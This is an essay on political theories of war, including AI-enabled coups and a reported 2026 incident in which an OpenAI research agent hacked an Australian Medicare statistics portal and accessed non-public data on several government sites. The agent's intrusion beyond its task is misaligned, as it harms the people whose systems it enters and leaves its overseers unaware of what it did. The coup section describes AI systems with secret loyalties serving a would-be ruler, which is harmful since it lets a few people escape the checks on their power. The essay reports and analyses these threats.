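The researchers who proposed the theory looked for these patterns in data on up to about 140 states between 1816 and 1993. Leaders with large coalitions were more reluctant to fight when the odds of victory were less than overwhelming, but leaders with small coalitions were not. Democracies also tried harder than other states to win wars that did not end quickly. But most countries with large coalitions are democracies, so these results would look much the same if some other feature of democracy, such as a free press, made leaders careful.

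That problem is at the centre of the best-known criticism of the theory. *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003) tried to show that coalition size matters even after controlling for democracy in general. *Democracy and the Logic of Political Survival* (Clarke and Stone 2008) found that the book's statistical method did not control for democracy. The two measures have a correlation of about 0.8, so a regression has to separate their effects. The book replaced the measure of democracy with only the part of it that coalition size could not predict. This attributed any effect the two measures shared to coalition size, exactly as if the analysis had left democracy out.

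When Clarke and Stone restored the original measure, 28 of the book's 70 estimates lost statistical significance and another 5 became significant in the opposite direction. The estimates for war were among those that changed sign. The data were also coarse, with only five possible values for W and three for S. W and W/S had a correlation of 0.99, so no test on these data could separate the effect of a large coalition from the effect of weak loyalty.

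Morrow, Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues (2008) replied in *Retesting Selectorate Theory*, accepting the criticism of the method but not the conclusion drawn from it. They ran new tests that controlled for other elements of democracy without the faulty step. Coalition size had the predicted, statistically significant effect on 28 of 31 public goods and private benefits. These results are good support for the claim that leaders with large coalitions govern differently, but weaker support for the claims about war, which need further assumptions about what leaders gain from victory and lose by defeat.

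Arena and Nicoletti (2014), in *Selectorate theory, the democratic peace, and public goods provision*, built simpler models on selectorate theory's core assumptions and found that these models do not clearly predict peace between democracies. That prediction depends on a few modelling choices that Arena and Nicoletti consider unjustified. They still think the size of the winning coalition is important, but expect leaders of inclusive regimes to favour club goods, which benefit a large group but not everyone.

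### Is it the leader's job or the general's neck?

In selectorate theory, democratic leaders are careful because they would lose office if they lost a war. Debs and Goemans (2010), in *Regime Type, the Fate of Leaders, and War*, explain the democratic peace in nearly the opposite way. In their model, a leader is more willing to make concessions when the outcome of a war has less effect on her hold on office and when losing office has milder consequences. They argue that democratic leaders are more willing to settle because wars affect their tenure relatively little and they fare relatively well after leaving office.

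The two accounts disagree about whether defeat endangers a democratic leader's tenure more than a dictator's. Kedziora and Stone (2009), in *Rulers and Generals*, cite a 2004 study by Chiozza and Goemans which found that defeat shortened the time in office of dictators and leaders of mixed regimes but had no effect on democratic leaders. That counts against selectorate theory, though it isn't decisive. If democratic leaders mostly fight wars they expect to win, the few they lose may be unusual ones that voters are ready to forgive.

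Kedziora and Stone also object that an autocrat who risks death if he loses power has at least as much reason to be careful as a president who risks retirement. They note that democracies tend to win even the wars that others start, which careful selection of targets cannot explain.

Their own explanation is that generals make worse decisions for autocrats about when to attack. In their model, a general receives a private signal about whether conditions favour an attack, but only a competent general can interpret it. The ruler sees only how the battle went and then decides whether to keep him. A general who can expect a comfortable retirement follows the signal, but one who may be executed if dismissed tries to protect his reputation instead. If the ruler rates him above the available replacements, he avoids battle, since a defeat could only lower the ruler's opinion of him. If the ruler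 rates him below them, he "gambles for resurrection", attacking whatever the signal in the hope that a victory will save him. An autocrat can't credibly promise his generals safety, because no institution would hold him to it.

This explains why democracies win but not why they choose the wars they do, so it could be true alongside either account of leaders' motives. *The Bar Fight Theory of International Conflict* (2015) offers a competing explanation, that democracies win because they fight alongside larger and more powerful groups of allies. Kedziora and Stone doubt that alliances explain much. In one set of 30 wars involving democracies, they count only six in which several democracies fought on the same side, and that side won four.

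If Kedziora and Stone are right, military AI could help autocracies more than democracies. An AI commander with no fear of execution could decide whether to attack or wait based on the conditions, and the autocrat would not have to promise it anything.

### Replacing the people a leader depends on

Leaders need many people besides those who formally choose them. Soldiers and police enforce their orders, officials run the state, and workers pay for it. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar point out in *AI-enabled coups* that even dictators depend on such people today. They argue that a few people, or even one, could take over a country, including an established democracy, with AI systems that surpassed the best human experts in areas such as weapons development, strategic planning and cyber offence. Heads of state, military officials and the leaders of the most advanced AI projects are the most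 likely to try.

The report gives three reasons for this. AI systems loyal to one leader could replace the people who would have refused to join a coup. Developers could build secret, hard-to-detect loyalties into AI systems. And a small group could have exclusive access to the most powerful systems.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) describes a slower change that could happen without anyone plotting it. Citizens support the state by paying taxes, serving in the security forces and taking part in the legal system. If AI replaces much of this support, the state will have less need of its citizens and less reason to invest in their skills or listen to them. The paper compares such a state to *rentier states*, which live on income from oil or other resources instead of taxing their people's work.

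Contributing to the state in these ways is different from belonging to the winning coalition, W. A conscript in a dictatorship contributes but has no say in who rules. A taxpayer in a democracy belongs to W because she votes, and she would keep her vote if she lost her job. AI reduces the number of people whose work a leader needs, but this reduces W only under further conditions.

In a dictatorship, AI could directly reduce W, the number of supporters a leader must satisfy. A ruler may need the support of ten generals because each commands soldiers who could overthrow her. If machines controlled from a single room replaced those soldiers, she would need only the support of the people who run that room. In a democracy, the electoral rules fix W, so a leader must break them to reduce it. She could do that more easily if she no longer needed soldiers to obey an unlawful order or officials to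 falsify a count.

### How much evidence each step has

The link between revenue and the treatment of citizens has the best evidence. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith, in *Political Survival and Endogenous Institutional Change*, study how leaders respond to the threat of revolution. A leader can suppress freedom of assembly and information, which makes it harder for opponents to organise, or provide more public goods to win them over. Suppression also makes people less productive, which reduces the revenue from taxing their work. If it cuts their earnings by 40 per cent, a government that raises all its revenue of 100 from those earnings loses 40, but one that raises 20 from them and 80 from oil loses only 8. In the data, governments whose revenue required little work from citizens tended to respond to the threat by providing fewer public goods and becoming more authoritarian.

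*Position* (2026), which advocates a tax on the use of AI, argues that revenue from taxing AI could have the same effect. It calls for governments to pass the tax soon, before they lose their incentive to look after citizens. But a tax on AI also makes the government depend more on AI and less on its citizens' work. The tax could pay for generous benefits, but citizens would still need some other means, such as the vote, to make sure they received them.

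The comparison with oil states is also less bleak than the paper suggests. The paper lists Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman as countries where most citizens live in abject poverty, but this is not true of Saudi Arabia or Oman. Their rulers share some of the oil income with a population that cannot vote them out, perhaps because that is a cheap way to prevent unrest. This suggests that people can still receive money from a government after losing their influence over it.

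There is less evidence about soldiers and police. Rulers have sometimes hired foreign guards because such guards have few ties to the local population, but a mercenary can desert or sell his services to a rival. No past ruler has had an army that needed almost no people, so we know from history only that those who command armed men often bring governments down. The argument about officials and courts is also plausible and untested.

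If W does shrink, the 2008 retests support the prediction that leaders will provide fewer public goods. A leader who becomes harder to remove may also govern worse over time. Melnick, Smith and Bueno de Mesquita find in *Political Life Cycles* that the longer leaders stay in power, the fewer benefits and freedoms they provide, and the larger the share of private rewards in what they do provide.

The last step, from a smaller W to more war, is the most doubtful. It relies on the disputed predictions about war and extends them to coalitions smaller than any in the data. Oil states also show that a government can be independent of its taxpayers without being warlike. Oman has often mediated between its neighbours, although Iraq under Saddam Hussein invaded two of its own.

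### New supporters and old rules

A leader with a machine army would still need people to build and maintain it. Engineers could refuse to update the software, a foreign manufacturer could stop supplying chips, and an AI company could withdraw its models. The leader would have to keep each of them satisfied, much as leaders must satisfy their generals now.

Whether this protects anyone else depends on how many such people there are. In the example with a budget of 100, suppose 50 engineers replace a coalition of 1,000 officers. Each engineer can get 2 in private rewards, and prefers that to a public good worth 1. The leader still has to satisfy the engineers, but she now does so with private rewards instead of public goods. A foreign chip supplier could be a more useful check, since it may have no interest in the spoils of her wars and could cut her off if she started one. It would have this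 leverage only until she had stockpiled enough chips or found another source.

Generals whose loyalty a dictator needs today can see that an automated army would make them dispensable, and they can oppose it while they still command soldiers. The dictator might avoid a revolt by automating one branch at a time, so that no single purchase threatens enough generals to provoke one.

Voting rules may hold up better than the argument about taxes and work implies. Retired people do not fight and pay little tax on earnings, yet democratic governments court them eagerly because they vote. If AI put most people in the same position, politicians who needed their votes would still have to please them. This is a strong objection to the idea that only economic dependence keeps governments responsive. The objection is weaker when the danger is a coup, because a vote matters only if someone enforces the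 result. Retired people can rely on working soldiers and officials to do that, but if AI had replaced people in those jobs, the population might have nobody to rely on.

### Would a leader with fewer supporters fight more?

A dictator with a small coalition often has more to fear from her own generals than from another country. To fight a war, she must give them weapons and large forces, and a victory may turn one of them into a popular rival. She may therefore prefer to keep the army weak and stay out of foreign wars. An automated army that only she could command would remove this reason for caution, unless she came to fear its operators instead.

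Greater safety at home has opposite effects on starting a war and ending one. Suppose a dictator has a 40 per cent chance of winning a war, and victory would be worth 0.3 times as much to her as her office. Her expected gain is 0.12. If defeat brings a 50 per cent chance of losing office, her expected loss is 0.3 and she stays at peace. If AI guards and surveillance cut that chance to 10 per cent, her expected loss falls to 0.06 and she attacks. Selectorate theory emphasises this danger.

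Suppose she is already losing a war and has a 20 per cent chance of victory, the same as the leader who gambled because any loss would remove her. If settlement and defeat each carry only a 10 per cent risk of removal, fighting on raises her chance of keeping office by only 2 percentage points, compared with 20 for the other leader, and even slight concern about the harm the war does would make her settle. This is closer to Debs and Goemans's view of secure leaders. AI that protected dictators might therefore lead to more wars but shorter ones. AI that made coups easier would make dictators less secure, so it might lead to fewer but longer wars.

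Both calculations assume that the leader could lose office. If AI reduced W almost to zero, she would have nobody to pay or fear, and selectorate theory would predict little about her behavior. Ten supporters may restrain a ruler who wants glory if they would lose more from the war than they could gain, but a ruler with no supporters to satisfy could fight for glory alone.

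## Companies and other private interests that draw states into war

A leader who wants peace, and whose supporters also want it, can still be drawn into a war that someone else started. A trading company with its own soldiers can begin fighting abroad before the government at home has heard of the dispute. By the time the government finds out, the peace may already have ended, and an unbiased leader may judge joining the war to be less damaging than staying out.

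### How a private quarrel becomes a public war

A company or other private body with its own profits and some power to use force can draw a state into war by getting into a dispute abroad. The state acquires a stake in the outcome because it taxes the company's trade, or because a defeat for its nationals would embarrass it in front of rivals. If the company gets into difficulty, the government sends money or troops at public expense.

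Suppose a company could attack a neighbouring ruler, with a 40 per cent chance of gaining £50 million and a 60 per cent chance of losing £60 million. On average it would lose £16 million, so it stays at peace. But if the government would cover £45 million of the loss, the company risks only £15 million of its own money. It would then gain £11 million on average, so it attacks. Taxpayers would lose £27 million on average and get no share of any winnings.

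The government could announce in advance that it will never pay for a rescue. But once the company has lost, abandoning it might cost the government £55 million in revenue and prestige, while a rescue costs only £45 million. The government therefore has a commitment problem with its own company, which will ignore the announcement if it foresees this.

Taxpayers lose more than the company gains, yet they are unlikely to stop the rescue. Spread over nine million taxpayers, the £27 million loss is £3 each, and few would write a letter to save that much. If the company has 1,100 shareholders, its £11 million gain is worth £10,000 to each, which gives them good reason to lobby for the guarantee. The company also already has a board and a paid staff to organise the effort.

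The shareholders therefore have a high political bias. Even if the leader has none, the company has already changed her options.

### The East India Company's wars

The best-known case is the English East India Company, founded in 1600. From 1661 it could raise its own forces, choose their commanders and make peace with non-Christian rulers. In *Outsourcing Empire*, Phillips and Sharman use the term *company-states* for for-profit trading firms whose charters gave them sovereign powers to wage war, make peace and govern. They argue that company-states, rather than sovereign states, drove European expansion.

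*Corporate Sovereign Awakening and the Making of Modern State Sovereignty* (2022) studies the East India Company using records of 16,740 meetings of its directors and shareholders between 1678 and 1795. A letter between England and India took about five months, so the directors waited about ten months for a reply. In that time, their officers could start a major war and agree peace terms. The directors therefore controlled events mainly by choosing the officers, and they resisted Parliament most fiercely when it tried to take over appointments.

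In 1756 the ruler of Bengal, Siraj ud-Daulah, attacked the East India Company's fort at Calcutta. Robert Clive recaptured the town in January 1757 and defeated Siraj at Plassey in June. By 1765 the Company had the right to collect taxes from about 10 million Bengalis, twice the population of England. It had fought its earlier wars for ports and trading rights, but conquest now brought in land revenue. Before the end of the century it fought four wars against Mysore and two against the Rohillas, and it also fought the Marathas and the French.

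The British state was drawn in at the same time. Royal and Company troops both fought the French between 1756 and 1763, and the Crown's lawyers implied that these were legally two simultaneous wars. In 1769 the Crown asked the Company to give the royal naval commander a vote in its councils in India. The directors gave him a say only on war and peace, and only when royal forces took part.

Revenue tied the East India Company more closely to the British state. In 1767 the Company agreed to pay Parliament £400,000 a year to settle who was entitled to Bengal's revenue. Within three years it could not pay, because of corruption, its wars and the loss of its American tea trade to smugglers. The prime minister, Lord North, proposed a bailout of £1.5 million if the Company accepted a governor-general in India. When Parliament also resolved that the Company's territory and army belonged to the state,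 the directors replied that they would rather refuse the money. North dropped the question of who owned Bengal. He also left the Company's monopoly alone, because it was the main way of bringing Indian money to Britain.

The Company had borrowed from the government before without accepting oversight, so its directors had reason to expect a rescue. It is harder to establish whether that expectation made them more willing to fight, because Bengal's taxes alone gave them enough reason to do so.

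War also protected the people who waged it from dismissal. In 1782 Parliament called on the directors to remove Warren Hastings, the governor-general, for imprisoning an Indian ruler. The directors agreed in August but reversed the decision in October, after Hastings had gained ground against the Marathas. They argued that it would be improper to remove him at so critical a time.

Parliament tightened its control with Pitt's India Act of 1784, which set up a board of commissioners and forbade the Company to pursue conquest. The directors had already told their officers to keep out of disputes between "Country Powers", meaning Indian states, but Hastings intervened in Delhi in June 1784, arguing that the Mughal emperor's authority was too fleeting to count as such a power. After Hastings returned to England, the House of Commons impeached him, and the House of Lords acquitted him in 1795 after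 a seven-year trial. The Company fought further wars in the 1790s and lost the government of India only in 1858.

Slow letters explain only part of this. According to *Corporate Sovereign Awakening and the Making of Modern State Sovereignty*, the directors in London also came to regard the Company's power in India as its own right, rather than a privilege lent by Crown and Parliament. Faster communication would have given the directors more control, but they often wanted the same things as their officers.

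### The Jameson Raid

By the 1890s the telegraph had removed most of the delay, but it did not prevent the Jameson Raid. Cecil Rhodes ran the British South Africa Company, which had a royal charter from 1889 and its own armed police. He was also prime minister of the Cape Colony and had a large stake in gold mining in the Transvaal, an independent republic governed by Boers (mainly descendants of Dutch settlers). Foreigners working there, many of them British, paid much of the tax but could not easily get the vote, and the mine owners disliked the government's monopolies.

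Rhodes and some of the mine owners planned a rising in Johannesburg and smuggled in rifles. They planned for Leander Starr Jameson, who administered the Company's territory, to ride in with the Company's police to support it. The British high commissioner would then step in as mediator, and the Transvaal would come under British influence. Jameson carried an undated letter asking him to protect women and children. Joseph Chamberlain, the minister responsible for the colonies, had transferred a strip of land on the Transvaal border to the Company, officially to protect a railway. Jameson assembled his men there.

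The rising stalled when the conspirators quarrelled, partly over whether to fight under the British flag. They telegraphed Jameson to wait, but he ignored the message and set out on 29 December 1895 with about 500 men. He surrendered to Boer forces on 2 January.

Chamberlain condemned the raid as soon as he learned it had begun, so the raiders got no rescue. But the raid still put Britain's prestige at stake. On 3 January the German emperor congratulated the Transvaal's president, Paul Kruger, on defending his country without the help of friendly powers. The British public turned its anger on Germany, and many treated Jameson as a hero. A London court sentenced him to 15 months in prison, of which he served only part. Rhodes resigned as prime minister of the Cape, but the Company kept its charter and governed Southern Rhodesia until 1923.

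The Transvaal rearmed and allied with the neighbouring Orange Free State, and in October 1899 both republics went to war with Britain. The war cost British taxpayers more than £200 million. About 22,000 British soldiers died, as did tens of thousands of Boer and African civilians in British camps. The raid had destroyed any trust between the two sides, but the war began nearly four years later, and historians disagree about what caused it. J. A. Hobson, who reported from South Africa at the time, blamed the mine owners. Iain Smith, in *The Origins of the South African War* (1996), put more weight on British officials who wanted to secure their country's supremacy in the region. If Smith is right, the Company made the war easier to start, but these officials had their own reasons for wanting it.

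### Were the companies tools of the state?

The opposing view is that governments were using the companies all along. A charter gave a ruler trade and conquest without having to pay for or manage them. The state could share in the proceeds of a successful venture and disown a failed one. Chamberlain's transfer of land to Rhodes is good evidence for this view. A parliamentary inquiry cleared Chamberlain in 1897, although Rhodes's side had withheld some of the telegrams. The historian Jean van der Poel later concluded in *The Jameson Raid* (1951) that Chamberlain had been complicit in the raid.

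A government would condemn a company's failed adventure whether or not it had planned the adventure, so its behaviour beforehand is better evidence of its role. If it was using the company, it should have known of the plan, been able to stop wars that it did not want, and paid less than fighting for itself would have cost. A government that the company drew in would have learned of the war late, tried to restrain the company without success, and paid for fighting that it would have rejected at the start. The East India Company's wars after 1784 fit this second pattern better, since Parliament had forbidden conquest by law. Jameson's case is mixed, because British officials helped with the preparations but he crossed the border against his own side's advice.

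States that arm foreign rebels face a similar problem, except that the state usually acts first. Salehyan (2010), in *The Delegation of War to Rebel Organizations*, argues that a government supports rebels to avoid some of the losses and expense of fighting a rival itself, but gives up some control. It may choose an incompetent or unreliable group because it knows too little about the candidates, or the group may pursue its own aims once it is armed.

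Governments often hand fighting to rebel groups. In Salehyan's figures, 134 of 285 rebel groups active since 1945 had an explicit or widely accepted link with a foreign government, and another 30 had an alleged one. He points out that standard data on disputes between states miss much of this. When he wrote, they listed no military dispute between Iran and Israel, although Iran was supporting Hezbollah and Hamas. The two countries have since fought each other directly. His figures show how often governments hand fighting to others, but not how often those others pulled a government into a war it did not want.

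Both accounts of the companies treat the government as one actor, which either controlled the company or lost control of it. The political scientist Jack Snyder, in *Myths of Empire* (1991), looked instead at coalitions inside the state. Each group in a coalition wants one kind of expansion or military spending, and backs the others' projects in return for their support. Together they can produce more expansion than any of them wanted.

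Suppose three groups each have a project that would bring its sponsor 5 and cost every group 2. Each project costs 6 in total, so the country loses overall, and two of the three groups would vote against it. But if two groups agree to support each other's projects, both pass. Those two groups each gain 5 and pay 4, while the third pays 4 and gains nothing. If the third group joins the bargain, all three projects pass, and each group gains 5 and pays 6, so everyone is worse off than with no projects.

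Snyder's main example is Germany before 1914. Heavy industry and the navy wanted a battle fleet, which antagonised Britain, and the landowners wanted grain tariffs, which hurt Russia. Each group accepted the other's policy, so Germany made enemies of both countries. To win public support, the coalition claimed that expansion would make the country safer, and some of its members came to believe it. Snyder thought democracies less prone to this because the burden of such policies is spread across the public, which has more say in a democracy. His evidence comes from a handful of great powers, so it supports the mechanism but doesn't show how common it is.

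### What AI companies want from foreign policy

AI developers and defence contractors have no charters to wage war, raise armies or govern territory, but that is less of a safeguard than it seems. Jameson's company had no authority to invade the Transvaal either, but he was able to because he had armed men near the border. An AI developer is in a similar position because its agents can reach foreign computer systems from its own data centre.

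The East India Company could profit from conquest by taking over Bengal's taxes, but an AI developer has little to gain from it. The developer may own data centres abroad, and it depends on advanced chips made in Taiwan, but a war would probably destroy those assets. It does have reason to ask its government for protection and access to markets, and governments do take up such requests. When Australia banned social media for children under 16 and introduced new rules for technology firms, both Washington and the companies criticised it, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). That was a regulatory dispute between allies, far short of a threat of force.

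Companies in the same industry can also have opposing interests. A chip maker that sells to China loses sales when relations worsen. The United States restricts exports of high-end chips to China but allows some under licence, including Nvidia's H200, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. A weapons maker profits from tension even if no war follows. A developer may benefit from its government's fear of falling behind a rival, because that fear can bring contracts and lighter regulation. If developers, contractors and hawkish officials each repeated the others' warnings about the rival, they would form a coalition of the kind Snyder describes without any of them wanting a war. This is a conjecture, which researchers could test by comparing what the companies lobby for with the positions their allies in government take, and by checking whether exporters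 cancel out the effect.

AI developers most resemble the East India Company when a government depends on them. The Company could bargain over its own bailout because Britain needed its revenue. Similarly, a government that ran its intelligence analysis on one developer's models would find it hard to punish that developer for an incident abroad. Punishing it would be easier if the government had competing suppliers. A company can also restrain an army that depends on it. In 2022 SpaceX declined a Ukrainian request to extend its satellite internet service to Crimea for an attack on the Russian fleet.

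### The break-in at an Australian government portal

An incident in 2026 shows how far a private agent can now go in the first step, acting abroad without authority. OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, had set an AI agent to research public spending on medicine as part of an internal test. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* describes what happened next, based on documents tabled in the Australian parliament. The agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of public models, tried and failed to get non-public data from one Australian health agency. Early on 19 June it turned to a portal for statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, hacked it, and retrieved both public and non-public data.

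The agent did little damage. It saw aggregate statistics and internal file names, and OpenAI found no evidence that it had opened patient records. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* quotes the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, describing the impact as "relatively minor".

OpenAI told Australia about the breach on 10 September, 83 days after it happened, by writing to an email address for security tips from the public. The company had recorded the breach by 12 August, during a review of past activity that it began after its agents attacked the software platform Hugging Face in July. It attributed the delay between discovering the breach and reporting it to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*.

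The Australian government was also slow. Staff saw the email the next day, confirmed the weakness on 15 September and rated the impact as low. The prime minister's office learned of the breach on 19 September, three months after it happened. The first public account was incomplete. Ministers initially thought that the agent's contact with three other government websites had been normal. By the time of a parliamentary hearing in October, OpenAI had confirmed that its agents had accessed data, some of it not public, within at least five federal and state sites. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed at the hearing that Australia might never have discovered the Medicare breach without the company's email.

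Distance delayed the East India Company's letters. In this case, the delay arose because OpenAI went up to 54 days without knowing what its agent had done, then took another 29 to report it. The motives also differed from those in Clive's case. OpenAI had nothing to gain from the break-in and said that its models had taken actions it did not intend, so the conflict was between the company's intentions and its own software's actions.

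The later steps towards war did not follow. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and set up a taskforce to consider, among other things, whether anyone had broken the law. OpenAI apologised and sent Kwon from the United States to answer questions in Sydney. The United States never staked its prestige on defending the company. The case therefore does little to show that AI companies will draw states into war, but it is good evidence that an agent can cross a border without its company or either government noticing.

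### The same break-in between rivals

Suppose an American company's agent entered a Chinese government network, or a Chinese company's agent entered an American one. The victim might well find the intrusion before the company did, and it would have to decide whether the other government had ordered it. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the researcher Christopher LaRoche says it is unclear how either government would assure the other that no deliberate attack was under way. A denial would not be convincing, since a government that had ordered the attack would deny it too. The company's logs might show what had happened, but the rival would have reason to suspect that someone had edited them, and the company would not want to share them if they revealed how its models work. Its executives would also be unlikely to travel to the rival's capital to testify.

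A channel for warnings can help, but it also makes an unreported accident look more like an attack. Suppose a government that finds an intrusion puts the chance that it was deliberate at 30 per cent, and would retaliate only if it thought the chance was above a third. Without a channel, it holds back. Now suppose there is a channel through which the other side reports 80 per cent of accidents before the victim finds them, and sends a false report in 20 per cent of deliberate attacks. After a report, the chance that the intrusion was deliberate falls to about 10 per cent. If no report comes, it rises to about 63 per cent, and the government retaliates. An accident that nobody noticed in time, like the one in Australia, is therefore more dangerous with the channel than without it. The remedy is for companies to detect and report nearly all such accidents, or for both governments to understand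 that many go unreported.

The United States and China have agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents but have said little about how it will work. In May 2026 they agreed to hold talks on AI (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026). In September they agreed to set up the channel and to speed up work on military crisis communications (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, 2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent says either side should be able to send prompt warnings about serious incidents involving its models. But public statements do not specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026). An investor quoted in The Straits Times also asks what counts as an incident, and whether a stolen model or a market crash would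 qualify.

Presidents Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, amid friction over chip exports. The next round of AI talks was due on 27 November, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a report in the Taiwanese newspaper UDN. Bessent has said the two leaders agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but VOA notes that no written statement after their talks included this.

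The US and Chinese armed forces have older arrangements for communicating. Their working group on crisis communication met in Washington on 2 and 3 November, and their navies later discussed safety at sea in Shanghai, according to Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026). A naval officer can report what his own ship has done, but an official at the AI channel would depend on a private company to find out what its agents had done and to say so promptly. Australia is considering a law that would require companies to report AI-related cybersecurity incidents, and OpenAI has said it would welcome one. Such a law would help rival states only if it required a company to tell its own government about break-ins abroad early enough for that government to warn the other side.

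## How biased advisers distort decisions for war

A government relies on its officials for information, much as it relies on a company to report what its software has done abroad. A leader who shares her citizens' interests can still start a bad war if her advisers keep her from learning how strong the enemy is. Even if she knows exactly how her advisers are biased and allows for it, some of what they know will not reach her.

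### What a biased adviser can credibly say

Advice is *cheap talk* when the adviser loses nothing by giving it and the recipient cannot verify it. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) shows how much such advice can convey when the adviser knows more than the decision-maker and wants something different. Its best-known example can be applied to a crisis in which a leader must choose how much to demand of an enemy. The enemy's weakness, m, lies between 0 (far too strong to challenge) and 1 (helpless). The leader thinks every value equally likely, but her adviser knows the true one. The best demand for her country equals m. If she demands y, her loss is (y − m)², so large errors hurt her much more than small ones. The adviser is a hawk who would like her to demand somewhat more, so his loss is (y − m − b)², where b is his bias.

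Suppose b is 0.1. If the leader believed any number the adviser gave, he would add 0.1 to the true number. If she subtracted 0.1 to correct for this, he would add 0.2, and so on until she could learn nothing from his numbers.

A vaguer report can still be credible. Suppose the adviser says only whether the enemy's weakness is below or above 0.3. The leader demands the midpoint of the range he reports, which is 0.15 if he says "below" and 0.65 if he says "above". When the true value is 0.25, he would like her to demand 0.35, which is closer to 0.15 than to 0.65, so he truthfully says "below". If the dividing line were 0.5 instead, the two demands would be 0.25 and 0.75. At a true value of 0.45, he would then want a demand of 0.55 and would falsely say "above".

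The line, a, must be where the adviser is indifferent between the two demands, a/2 and (1 + a)/2. His preferred demand at that point, a + b, is therefore halfway between them, so a + b = (1 + 2a)/4, which gives a = 0.5 − 2b. If b = 0.1, the line is at 0.3. If b = 0.25, the line is at 0, so he would say "above" whatever he knew, and the leader would learn nothing. An adviser with a small enough bias can draw more than one line.

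| Adviser's bias b | Most he can credibly report | Leader's average loss | Her average loss if he decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The exact value | 0 | 0 |
| 0.05 | Below 0.13, 0.13 to 0.47, or above 0.47 | 0.016 | 0.0025 |
| 0.1 | Below or above 0.3 | 0.031 | 0.01 |
| 0.2 | Below or above 0.1 | 0.061 | 0.04 |
| 0.25 | Nothing | 0.083 | 0.0625 |

When the adviser's bias is 0.1, the leader demands 0.65 whether the enemy's weakness is 0.35 or 0.95. If it is 0.35, she demands nearly twice what she should, and the enemy may fight rather than concede, even though her adviser has told her nothing false. This also hurts the adviser, whose average loss is 0.041, compared with 0.01 if he could commit to telling the whole truth.

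The last column suggests the odd remedy of letting the hawk decide. He would demand 0.1 too much every time, but he would use everything he knows. This works only if his bias is small, the leader is right about its size, and the hawk knows the truth.

In the laboratory experiments of *Overcommunication in strategic information transmission games*, advisers were somewhat more honest than the model predicts and revealed more information. They revealed less when their interests diverged further from the decision-maker's, as the model predicts, and average earnings were close to the predicted ones.

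### An intelligence agency that wants war

*War as an Internal Information Problem* (Davis 2021), a draft its author labels extremely preliminary, adds a biased adviser to a bargaining model of war. The leader of country A offers the leader of country B a share of something worth 1, and B's leader accepts or fights. A's chance of winning is its military capability divided by the two countries' combined capability, and war costs each side c. Both leaders are unbiased. B's leader knows both countries' capabilities, but A's leader knows only B's. A's capability may be high, medium or low, with low meaning zero.

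On A's side, only the intelligence agency knows whether A's capability is high, medium or low. The agency values victory more than the leader does, enough to prefer war to the settlement A could get at high or medium capability. At low capability A cannot win, so the agency wants peace and reports the capability honestly. Otherwise it reports "high", because if the leader believed an honest report of "medium", she would make an offer that B would accept, and there would be no war.

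Suppose A is equally likely to have high or medium capability, and would win a war with probability 0.75 if high and 0.5 if medium. War reduces each side's payoff by 0.1. B would accept 0.15 from a strong A but would insist on 0.4 from a medium one. If the agency reports "high" in both cases, A's leader can offer 0.4, which B always accepts, and keep 0.6. If she offers 0.15 instead, she gets 0.85 when A is strong and a war worth 0.4 to her when it is not, for an average of 0.625. She therefore makes the lower offer, which leads to war half the time. Honest reports would have given her 0.725 on average and no war. With these numbers, the agency reports medium capability as high if it values victory at more than 1.4 times what the leader does.

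Davis proves that if the agency is biased as described and A's leader finds the gamble worthwhile, war occurs with positive probability, even though she has no uncertainty about B and B's leader has complete information. The gamble would not be worthwhile if she thought high capability only 40 per cent likely after hearing the report. The low offer would then be worth 0.58 on average, so she would offer 0.4 and keep the peace. Davis also proves that if the agency is unbiased, there is an equilibrium in which it always tells the truth and peace always follows. This does not rule out other equilibria, such as one in which A's leader ignores the agency.

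Davis concedes that an enemy will rarely know a country's forces better than the country's own leader does. He assumes that the enemy does know better in order to show that ignorance of one's own side can be enough to cause a war. A more serious limitation is that the agency faces no penalty when the war reveals that A was weaker than the agency had reported.

In both models, the harm comes from the difference between the adviser's preferences and the leader's, so a dovish official who serves a hawkish president also has trouble being believed. Davis offers Donald Trump's first term as a speculative example. Many of Trump's senior advisers disagreed with him about foreign policy, and some tried to control which documents he saw. This gave him a strategic reason to disregard their briefings, whatever his other reasons, but doing so may have made a miscalculation more likely.

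### When a hawk advises against war

The political scientist Calvert showed in 1985 that a leader can sometimes do better with advisers who share her leaning than with neutral ones, even if their advice is no easier to get. Myers (1998), in *When biased advice is a good thing*, applied Calvert's argument to foreign policy. A recommendation that goes against an adviser's known bias can alert a leader to a danger in a way that a neutral adviser's recommendation cannot.

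The argument depends on advice being less detailed than the evidence behind it. Suppose a leader thinks a planned war has an 80 per cent chance of going well, and would cancel it only if the chance fell below 50 per cent. Two advisers see the same evidence, but each can say only "fight" or "don't fight".

| What the evidence looks like | If the war would go well | If it would go badly |
|---|---|---|
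| Encouraging | 70% | 30% |
| Mildly discouraging | 30% | 40% |
| Damning | never | 30% |

The neutral adviser says "don't" whenever the evidence is discouraging or damning. When he does, the chance that the war would go well falls to 63 per cent, but the leader still fights, so his advice never changes her decision. The hawk says "don't" only when the evidence is damning, so when he does, she knows the war would go badly and cancels it. She learns little from his approval, which raises the chance of success only from 80 to 85 per cent. A leader who surrounds herself with hawks may therefore be acting sensibly, as long as she isn't reassured when they agree with her. If the neutral adviser could describe the evidence in full, he would be at least as useful as the hawk.

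### What American presidents heard from their departments

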